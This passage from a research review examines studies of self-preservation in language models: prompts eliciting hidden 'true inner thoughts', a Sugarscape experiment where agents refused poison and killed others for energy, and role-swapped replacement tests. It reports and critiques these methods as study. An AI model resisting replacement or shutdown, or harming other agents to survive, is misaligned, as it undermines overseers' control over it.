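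A later study, *Survive at All Costs* (2026), used a more suggestive prompt. It asked models for the "superficial thoughts" they would show to users and for their "true inner thoughts", which nobody else would know. It counted a response as self-preserving if either set of thoughts ended in a decision to preserve the model. A response would therefore count even if the model was only writing a plausible secret motive for a fictional AI.

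Instrumental reasoning may also explain the refusals in the poison experiment. According to the prompt, an agent stepping on poison would "die soon", and a dead agent can't collect treasure, so a model that cared only about the task might refuse because it expected to fail. This explains the attacks less well, because those agents had no task to complete. An agent could gain at most 20 units of energy by killing the other, enough to stand still for about 20 more steps, which would help little unless it hoped to find more energy elsewhere.

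*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for self-preservation separately from a model's opinion of the options. It gives the same model the same decision twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed replacement, and measures how often the model recommends keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second. A model with a consistent view of which system is better would make the same recommendation both times. Role-play remains a possible explanation for switching, because a model that simply argued for its assigned side would also switch.

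Neither of these 2026 studies reruns the Sugarscape experiment. A replication could test the explanations by changing one detail at a time over many more trials. It could describe death neutrally, for example as the end of a run, and remove the references to descendants and killing. It could also guarantee that the poison takes effect only after the agent delivers the treasure. An agent that refused only because it expected to fail the task should then go through the poison.
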